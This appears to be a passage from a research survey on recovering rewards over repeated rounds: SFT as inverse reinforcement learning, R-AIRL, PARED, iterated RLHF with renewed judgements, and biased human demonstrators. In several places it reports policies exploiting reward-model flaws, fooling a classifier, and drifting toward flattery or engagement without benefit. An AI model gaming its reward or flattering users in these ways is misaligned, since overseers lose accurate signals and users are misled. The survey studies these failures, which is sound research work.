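$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The demonstrations give the first answer 60% of the time, and the model initially gives it 90% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share falls to 79%, 70%, 65% and then 63% over four rounds. Each round changes the model less than the last, even though nothing is going wrong. At exactly 60%, another round would leave the model unchanged, and the implicit reward would be zero for both answers. The reward fades in the same way in GAIL and in the carpet example.

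SPIN started from a model that had already been through SFT and reused 50,000 of the SFT prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and the last two together added about 1. Two further passes of ordinary SFT added less than 1 point, and training for longer within the first round didn't match the gain from starting a second. So comparing the demonstrations with fresh answers from the latest model helped.

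Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that fixed demonstrations limit how well a model can perform. They describe the demonstrations as human, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the target was another language model's style.

### Fine-tuning already recovers a reward

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so SFT yields a reward as well as a policy. The proof relies on text having deterministic dynamics.

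A language model produces a number for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities by the Boltzmann formula. If the numbers are read as action values, then log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), as for any Boltzmann chooser. With no discounting, the reward implied for a token is Q(s,a) − V(s′), the value of choosing it minus the value of the text that results. For a response of H tokens, with V equal to zero at the end,

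$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

On the demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning maximises the left side, which is the implied reward of the response minus the value at the start, while SFT maximises the right side. The equivalence assumes no extra penalty on the reward. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, treating SFT as a search for the reward hidden in the demonstrations. In both cases, the reward is determined only up to shaping.

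This limits what a second round can add. If SFT has fitted the demonstrations as well as possible, it has also found a reward that explains them as well as possible. The model itself writes the answers between rounds, so they can't contain new information about the expert, and any further gain must come from another source.

One source is the environment. The proof covers text that the model writes alone, but in ALFWorld the game also returns text after each action. By playing, InversePRM's model learns the effects of actions that the expert never took. This gives it new information about the dynamics, though not about what the expert wants, and may explain much of the large gain over SFT.

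Limiting the reward's range also prevents the model from treating a few demonstrations as proof that every other answer is bad. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, only one of which appears in the demonstrations. SFT pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. Suppose instead that the reward must lie between 0 and 2, and the model maximises it with a penalty, weighted 1, for moving away from an even split. The demonstrated answer then gets about 79%, and the other two get about 11% each.

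They also trained models on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons. On new pairs, the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected answers, while models trained with a learned reward gave higher probability to the preferred ones. Reward learning raised the average score on general benchmarks only slightly, from 59.5% to 61.0%.

A model can also make better use of the reward it already has. Li, Vu and colleagues ran RL with the reward

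$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log \pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. Using log π_SFT alone would favour short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. Subtracting the halfway model's score removes most of this bias and rewards whatever the model learned in the second half of training.

With the same prompts and demonstrations, the resulting models beat their SFT versions in 55 to 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, across four base models and three sets of prompts. Without the subtraction, they won only 40 to 51%. When the saved copy came from late in training, the two models were so similar that the reward almost disappeared. The gains may not mean that the models learned more about the expert, because RL on a fixed reward tends to concentrate a model on its highest-scoring answers, and a judge may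 prefer those answers anyway.

The same work includes a theorem that the reward's error is at most a constant times the difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancies. The proof defines the "correct" reward as the one with the smallest penalty, so a smaller error need not mean that the reward better captures what the expert values. For example, if the penalty is the sum of squared rewards, the correct reward is zero everywhere, and the theorem describes a reward that shrinks toward zero as the policy improves.

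### R-AIRL: rewards for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the cycle to the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to score the tokens of this reasoning. It alternates three updates of the classifier with one RL update of the model, because finding the best policy for each new reward would take too much computation. *rePIRL* (2026), a related method, also uses an imperfect policy and reweights its samples to compensate.

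A classifier that only separates the expert's reasoning from the model's could learn to recognise the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore sorts the examples by their final answers. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any of the model's attempts that reach the expert's answer. The negative examples are attempts that reach a different answer, plus expert reasoning with errors added.

Much of the method's success comes from this sorting. In a test with a smaller model, it raised accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 31% to 56%. Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external check on answers, but when the expert is right, checking for agreement with the expert also checks the answer. R-AIRL therefore learns partly from correctness, and it would be harder to use for tasks such as essays, where two good answers rarely match.

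The next table shows accuracy on the arithmetic problems for three models. The rows differ in how often the classifier scores the reasoning. The last row shows results from RL with the true answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| R-AIRL, last token only | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| R-AIRL, every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
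| R-AIRL, every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| RL with true answers | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Scoring only the last token nearly matched RL with the true answers. Scoring every token gives more detailed feedback but also more classifier errors for the model to exploit, and in one case accuracy fell far below SFT's.

R-AIRL did less well on medical and general science questions. Its four wins over SFT there were by about 1.7 to 2.5 points, with error margins of about 2 points on each score, and Llama did better with SFT on both subjects. Across all three subjects, including arithmetic, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, but this counts the best of its three versions each time.

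The training curves show that progress is hard to judge from the learned reward or the classifier's accuracy. On the science questions, the reward sometimes rose, or the accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting improvement in the answers. A classifier can fail because the model has become as good as the expert or because the model has learned to fool it. Fanconi and colleagues limited this problem by keeping the version of each model that got the most validation answers right, which again required knowing the correct answers.

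### Reusing the reward

R-AIRL's rewards were more reliable for ranking than for training. When a model wrote 16 solutions and the program picked the one with the highest reward, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17 points, came from the training run that had collapsed to 38.4%. So a reward can be good enough to choose among a few existing answers but too flawed for RL, which searches for anything that scores highly.

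The rewards also carried over to other subjects and models. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 to rank solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. All 18 combinations of reward and subject improved accuracy, by 2 to 13 points. One reward learned from medical reasoning helped with arithmetic as much as a reward learned from arithmetic did. This is some of the best evidence that a reward recovered from language demonstrations can work beyond its original task. The rewards probably reflect general signs of careful reasoning more than knowledge of a subject. The experiment did not test whether a new model could be trained on a transferred reward.

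The reward can also help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues took correct arithmetic solutions, changed one number or operation in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model, the drop was within one token of the change 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the classifier had seen the same kinds of artificial error in training, so mistakes that models make naturally may be harder to find.

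### PARED: a reward that people can read

A network that reads the whole response can base its reward on almost anything in it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length of the response. Its method, PARED, fits a simple classifier to these features, their squares and their products, so a person can read the weights to see what the reward favours.

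The demonstrations were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions. Another language model compared each trained version with the original, and the win rates exclude ties. SFT won 79.0% of the comparisons, PARED alone 72.1%, and PARED after SFT 85.8%, so the reward added something that SFT had not extracted from the same demonstrations.

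Some of that extra information came from the features. When RL started from the original model, using the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, with nothing learned from demonstrations, gave a win rate of 72.4%, about the same as PARED. When RL started after SFT, the plain average won only 73.8%, clearly less than PARED with its learned weights. With a Gemma model, the plain average did better than PARED after SFT, winning 75.9% compared with 61.8%.

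PARED is also an unusually direct test of whether repeating reward recovery helps. Wiliński and colleagues compared a reward fitted once and then frozen with one refitted on the model's latest responses throughout training.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
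| Without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The frozen reward failed badly after SFT because it favoured long responses. The average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward scored the model's responses above the expert's in more than 90% of comparisons. Refitting the reward corrected this, because once the model's responses became too long, greater length no longer indicated that a response came from the expert. The average then stayed near 648 tokens.

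But removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting the reward when training started after SFT, and much better than refitting when it started from the original model. Once length was removed, refitting added only about 1 point. So in this experiment, repeated recovery helped mainly by correcting the reward's reliance on length, which a designer could have spotted in the weights and removed. This doesn't show that the reward became valid in more situations.

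Better responses also did not always come with closer imitation of the expert. The distance between the model's features and the expert's fell by 69% when training started from the original Qwen model, but it increased in the reported runs that started after SFT. The judge still preferred the model from those runs to the one from SFT alone, though part of that preference may reflect a bias in the judge toward certain styles or lengths.

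Wiliński and colleagues note that the reward signal weakens as the model approaches the demonstrations. After SFT, the refitted reward ranked the expert above the model only about 54% of the time. PARED slows this weakening by giving the first model's responses half of the weight in every refit, so the reward still penalises some of the early faults. Training a new model from scratch on the final reward would show whether that is enough, but the experiments only continue training the model whose responses were used to fit the reward.

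## Does the reward improve or drift when human judgements are renewed each round?

The reward usually improves when people judge the latest outputs in every round, because the new judgements cover what the policy now does. In the most detailed experiment, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Results are worse if developers discard old judgements or keep training a policy that has already gone wrong. A reward model that learns from automatic labels can also improve for a while, but those labels contain no new information about human judgements.

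### Learning from comparisons

RLHF usually starts with a language model already trained with SFT, and a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of the language model's responses. The formula for these choices is the Boltzmann model with two options, usually called the *Bradley-Terry model*. It depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the reward model can rank answers to the same question, but its scores for different questions may not be comparable.

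RL then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

where r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the two models are identical. At 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical response is about 150 times as probable under the new model as under the old one.

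As Zeng and colleagues show, the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula weighted by the starting model's probabilities, with 1/λ in place of β. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the trained model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with λ = 0.1.

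Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations in a repeated cycle. As the learner approaches the expert, GAIL's classifier has less difference to detect between them, but a person can still say which of the learner's two latest answers is better. However, as with takeovers, people judge only what the current policy does.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

RL reinforces responses that score highly for any reason, including the reward model's mistakes. In *overoptimisation*, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models were trained on 90,000 of its comparisons, and a language model was then trained on their scores.

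The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

under RL, and d(a − bd) under best-of-N selection. Here a reflects the initial gain and b reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-N score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

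### Why reward models go out of date

A reward model learns from the outputs of one policy. RL then changes that policy, so its new outputs may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The usual remedy is to collect judgements of the new outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Anthropic with being the first to renew human judgements each round, for its 2022 assistant. Anthropic's reward model had been unreliable for high-scoring responses, where it had little data. Meta also collected new human labels for Llama 2, as Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers continually update both the preference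 data and the reward models.

Meta's more recent work on social chatbots shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators judged which responses were more engaging, and the developers refitted the reward model on all the data collected so far. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators about responses in existing conversations, where guessing would give 50%.

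| Reward model's latest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on the batches it had learned from and much worse on later ones. When annotators chatted with the characters, accuracy on later batches was 50–55%. Refitting raised accuracy on each new batch to 61–67%, with little loss on the old ones. Changes in the policy probably explain only part of this drop, since the users, their conversations and the product were changing too.

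The table also gives a rough test of whether the reward was becoming more general. If it was, each reward model should have predicted the next batch better than the previous model had predicted its own next batch. The successive figures are 57%, 56% and 62%, and for the live chats they are 50%, 51% and 55%. The final increase is encouraging, but most of the improvement was on kinds of data that the reward model had already seen.

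### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole cycle under controlled conditions. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model picked the better answer to each, and a new reward model was trained on these choices. The policy was then trained on that reward for 6,000 steps. They ran each version of the cycle for four rounds, using eight random seeds for every version except one, which had four.

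The learned reward came closer to the gold reward over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

In the most successful version, the policy restarted from its original checkpoint each round. This makes every round a kind of retraining test, since the new reward had to train a policy that earlier rewards hadn't improved. The better gold scores are therefore evidence of a better reward as well as a better policy. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because the prompts always came from the same dataset.

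Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. In every round, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from the data. This comparison can also miss errors, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different responses.

Fresher judgements helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, since a version that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons still clearly improved on the first round. Having more data may also have helped the best version, which had 4,000 comparisons by the last round. The first round's 1,000 were fewer than Gao and colleagues had found necessary for a useful reward model.

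Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested the effect of fresher judgements on a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. One version collected all its judgements on the starting model's responses. Another updated the policy after every 25,600 judgements and did better with the same total number of judgements. Updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 judgements did better still.

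The most efficient version also chose which responses to compare. It kept 100 slightly different estimates of the reward and collected judgements on the pair for which those estimates differed most. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched the results of one-off collection with 200,000. In one example, the two responses in the most informative pair labelled a comment "positive" and "neutral", while those in the least informative pair both said "positive" in different words.

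### What to carry over between rounds

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of using the earlier rounds' data, reward models and policies.

Keeping all past comparisons worked best, with the clearest advantage when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its start. A mix of old and new comparisons, with the total held at 1,000, did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Old comparisons probably stay useful because a restarted policy begins by writing the kind of response they cover. InversePRM pooled its learner's past moves for a similar reason. However, keeping every comparison makes each round of reward training longer than the last.

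Combining the reward models themselves was less effective. When the models were small, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, with 160-million-parameter models, training the policy on either the average or the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all the comparisons.

Restarting each round from the original checkpoint was the safest choice of starting policy, although it discards earlier training and limits how far the policy can develop. Policies that continued from the previous round often overoptimised early and never recovered. Their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while restarted policies that sampled data the same way kept improving. Long training had made the continued policies' responses less varied, so they rarely produced the better responses that a corrected reward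 could have reinforced.

A compromise is to start each round from weights partway between the last round's starting and final weights. With this method, results improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had gone furthest wrong did not recover.

However, restarting the policy isn't always necessary. Asghari and colleagues' best methods never restart it. They collect new judgements after every small update, so the policy has little time to move beyond the reward model's data. Wolf and colleagues' policies, by contrast, trained for thousands of steps between renewals. Earlier methods that renewed judgements after every small update improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, which made the updates raise the probability of good responses slightly more than they lowered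 the probability of bad ones.

### Can renewed judgements make the reward worse?

No theorem guarantees that the rounds will converge. Wolf and colleagues connect the problem to *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data they later learn from. A reward model is stable if, after a policy is trained on it, refitting it to judgements of that policy's outputs leaves it unchanged. Repeated refitting converges to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. RL can break this condition. In the carpet example, a tiny change in the weights can switch the best policy from all carpet to all tiles.

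*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that some related methods can oscillate forever or lose the variety in their responses. It also identifies settings that guarantee stability. But a stable reward model could still be wrong about responses that its policy never generates.

Refitting can also reinforce a reward model's errors. In a simulation from *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), the policy first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, although the reward model kept receiving correct labels. This was most likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true reward. A small network has to give up accuracy in some places to gain it in others, and the policy's behaviour determines where the new data come from. The network also trained on only the 50 latest samples,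 with five new ones per round, so its training data never went back more than ten rounds.

Their remedy makes the policy account for the next refit of the reward model. In its simplest form, it rewards responses whose scores rose in the reward model's latest update and penalizes those whose scores fell. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, a version for pairwise comparisons won 55% of the decided contests against ordinary repeated RLHF, and a version that could consult the judge's true preferences won 63%. The 55% win rate is a fairly small gain, but it suggests that changes in the reward model's scores contain useful information about its errors.

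Fresh judgements can also fail to correct a fault that tends to come with something people like, because a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), repeated RLHF substantially reduced the spread of such a fault only in the fifth round, when quality also improved more slowly.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

A simulated judge makes these experiments affordable and gives them an exact target. But the judge is itself a large learned reward model, so the small reward model may move closer to it by copying its mistakes, without moving closer to human preferences. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated judge to train and evaluate their models, so their win rates can't reveal the judge's errors.

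A simulated judge also applies the same standard every time. Asghari and colleagues' judge chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as the reward model assumes. Real people are less consistent and disagree with one another.

Disagreement among annotators can obscure a reward model's improvement. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge each pair. After training, a reward model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% on labels picked at random from the three. The second result alone might have suggested that the training had barely worked.

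Their project also provides an example of overoptimisation with real users. A reward model based on user conversations rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. Another, based on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers then treated large disagreements between the two reward models, or win rates above 65%, as warning signs, and the next three versions brought engagement back up. Disagreement isn't a reliable warning sign in every system, though, since it gave no warning in Choudhury's work on AgentPRM.

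The tests with users gave Meta a check independent of the reward model, and seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. But engagement is only one measure of what people want, and a chatbot could hold someone's attention without helping them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) points out that repeated updates from user preferences could strengthen a trait such as flattery each time.

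### Mutual-Taught: updating the reward without new human labels

Human judgements are expensive, so Shi and colleagues tried to update the reward model without them. Their method, Mutual-Taught, starts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an existing reward model of the same size. It then works as follows:

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the policy trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses.
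2. The old and new policies both answer another set of prompts, and the program labels the new policy's answer as the better one.
3. The program discards pairs in which the current reward model strongly prefers the old answer. A fresh copy of the original reward model trains on the rest, together with pairs that the original had labelled.
4. The policy trains again, using the updated reward model.

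The second step assumes that training has improved the policy. If the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the new labels will train the reward model to reward that behaviour even more. Shi and colleagues prove that their loop never gets worse, but the proof assumes that these labels are unbiased, which they may not be if the policy has exploited such a flaw.

The method worked well at first. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with reference answers, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 38.4% and then 54.1%. Three rounds of training with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts for the policy.

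The reward model improved too, but unevenly. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of the net gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Average accuracy across the other three categories, two for chat and one for safety, barely changed.

Shi and colleagues also used the rewards to train a different language model, Mistral 7B. It reached 42.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with the original reward model, 45.5% with the first update and 46.8% with the second. This is close to a retraining test, and it shows that the updated rewards also helped train a policy other than the one that had helped to produce them. Mistral's training prompts came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that the reward would work on very different tasks.

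To see what happens over more rounds, they split the policy's training prompts into four sets. The middle column of the next table shows how often the reward model rated the new policy above the previous one.

| Round | Reward model prefers the new policy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy, but GPT-4's judgements showed a clear decline. Shi and colleagues stop when the reward model's preference falls below 60%, a rule that would have kept the third policy. They warn that unlimited rounds could lead to overoptimisation.

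A second pass through the full procedure on the same prompts improved both models again. Shi and colleagues used the trained models only to produce better data for this pass, and restarted training from the original networks. Wolf and colleagues' results also support restarting.

Mutual-Taught gets its information about human preferences mainly from the original reward model, which ranks the first responses, labels part of the later data and provides the starting weights for every update. Reusing this model can slow drift, but it can't correct the model's mistakes about what people want. That would take new human judgements. A small set of these kept out of training would also show when the policy had started to get worse.

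## Can the cycle corrupt the objective it is learning?

The cycle can corrupt the objective it is learning in two ways that more rounds may not fix. If the learner models the expert's mistakes wrongly, new data can make it more certain of the wrong reward. The policy also affects what the expert sees and corrects, so some learners can gain by steering the expert towards an objective that is easier to satisfy. But this influence can also be useful, because it lets people teach and learners create informative situations.

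### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose a person can carry a full cup slowly or fast. Walking fast saves time worth 1 point but has a 20% chance of causing a spill, which loses 10 points. Walking slowly is therefore better by 1 point on average. The person wrongly thinks the chance of a spill is only 5%, so walking fast seems better by 0.5 points. Choosing by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the person walks fast on 62% of trips.

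The learner uses the true chance of a spill and the true value of the time saved, and it assumes that the person knows both. To fit the 62%, the spill cost c must satisfy 1 − 0.2c = 0.5, which gives c = 2.5, a quarter of the true cost. The standard error of this estimate falls from about 1.0 after 100 trips to about 0.1 after 10,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A robot trained on this reward walks fast and, under the true reward, loses an average of one point per trip.

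Corrections from the same person would help only if watching the robot spill one cup in five changed the person's mind. Otherwise, the person would still believe in the 5% risk and would object to a robot that walked slowly.

If the learner accounted for the false belief, it would solve 1 − 0.05c = 0.5 instead and get the right cost of 10. Even a rough estimate of the bias helps. If the learner assumed that the person believed the risk was 8%, it would infer a cost of 6.25, which is too low but still high enough to make the robot walk slowly.

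In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same pattern with simulated people who had biases such as optimism and shortsightedness. Treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could leave the learner with a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the person's behaviour. In one grid, a shortsighted person went to a small reward nearby because they didn't plan far enough ahead to take a larger one into account. A learner that assumed Boltzmann choices would conclude that the larger reward wasn't worth much more. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better estimates than the Boltzmann model.

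A learner can infer more about the reward from a biased expert than from a perfectly rational one, if it models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. Watching this driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward, but only because the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned.

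### Why behaviour alone can't separate errors from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always return the same policy.

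At least three explanations fit the person with the cup:

- They put the cost of a spill at 10 points and underestimate the risk.
- They put the cost at 2.5 points and know the risk.
- They like spills and dislike saving time, but tend to choose whatever seems worse to them.

More trips can't show which of these explanations is right. New environments may not help either, although they can reduce the reward ambiguity that remains even when the expert is perfect. If the person underestimates every spill risk by a factor of four, all three explanations predict the same behaviour on every floor.

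One could reply that the learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code can turn the behaviour into a useless explanation. For example, the reward could be 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This is close to the simplest explanation possible.
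3. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, which takes more information.

A program can also reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise rather than maximise it. This takes very little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The third step is the least certain. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, but they don't prove it. The whole argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. Still, the sign reversal alone is a serious problem for a learner that relies only on simplicity.

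They conclude that designers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. For example, a designer could assume that people don't want to spill drinks. People probably rely on shared assumptions like this when they judge one another, but a learner can't get them from behaviour alone. Without such assumptions, whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the maximum under some reward that fits the behaviour.

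### How sensitive is reward recovery to small errors?

A designer who makes such assumptions will still get some details slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much such errors affect the learned reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward, which is a very large distance. These results cover optimal, Boltzmann and entropy-regularised experts.

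Potential-based shaping helps explain the result for the discount factor. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99 when the true value is 0.98. It treats adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward as harmless, but the harmless terms have the form 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference is 0.01Φ(s′). If the potential of the cellar is 1,000, the learned reward can contain an unjustified bonus of 10 points for going there. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in γ can have a large effect.

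Small errors in the estimate of the expert's policy also rule out a guarantee. Someone who barely cares which door the robot uses will choose almost at random, and a slight error in the observed frequencies can reverse their apparent preference. The mistake matters little, because the person loses little if the robot uses the wrong door, but the distance measure doesn't reflect this because it ignores the size of the rewards.

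A wrong value of β does no harm by this measure, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown. It only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. (The scale does matter if a designer adds the inferred reward to another one, as in MEReQ.)

These are all worst-case results, so they show that a small error *can* lead to a very wrong reward, not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still among them. In the spill example, the cost of a spill is the only unknown, so the inferred reward cannot include a huge potential. If the person thought the risk was 19% instead of 20%, the learner would infer a cost of 9.5 instead of 10.

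### Can a learner discover the mistakes from data?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, so that it could learn the demonstrator's biases. The demonstrators were programs that navigated 14 × 14 grids, and some were overconfident, shortsighted or easily diverted by nearby rewards. Half of them also chose their actions with Boltzmann noise.

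The method assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. It also assumes either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the grids or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adapts to the demonstrator.

The table shows the true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first column of results is an average over 12 kinds of demonstrator.

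| Method | All demonstrators | Overconfident, no noise | Unbiased, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67.0 | 87.5 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7 | 70.7 | 90.7 |
| Network learns biases, some rewards known | 89.5 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Network learns biases, starts near optimal | 86.4 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Network learns biases, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
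| Exact planner, assumes optimal choices | 71.9 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. But when the demonstrator wasn't noisy, the neural network's planning errors reduced performance more than the biases did. An exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption scored 97.5% with the overconfident demonstrator, well above either successful learning method. The exact planner did worse with noisy demonstrators because it had to treat noise as deliberate choice. Shah and colleagues therefore describe their findings as mixed.

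The version without a near-optimal start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved, compared with 64% for the version with a near-optimal start. Yet the reward it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, while the other version's earned 88.5%. Accurate predictions in new environments are therefore weak evidence for a reward if the planner can take almost any form.

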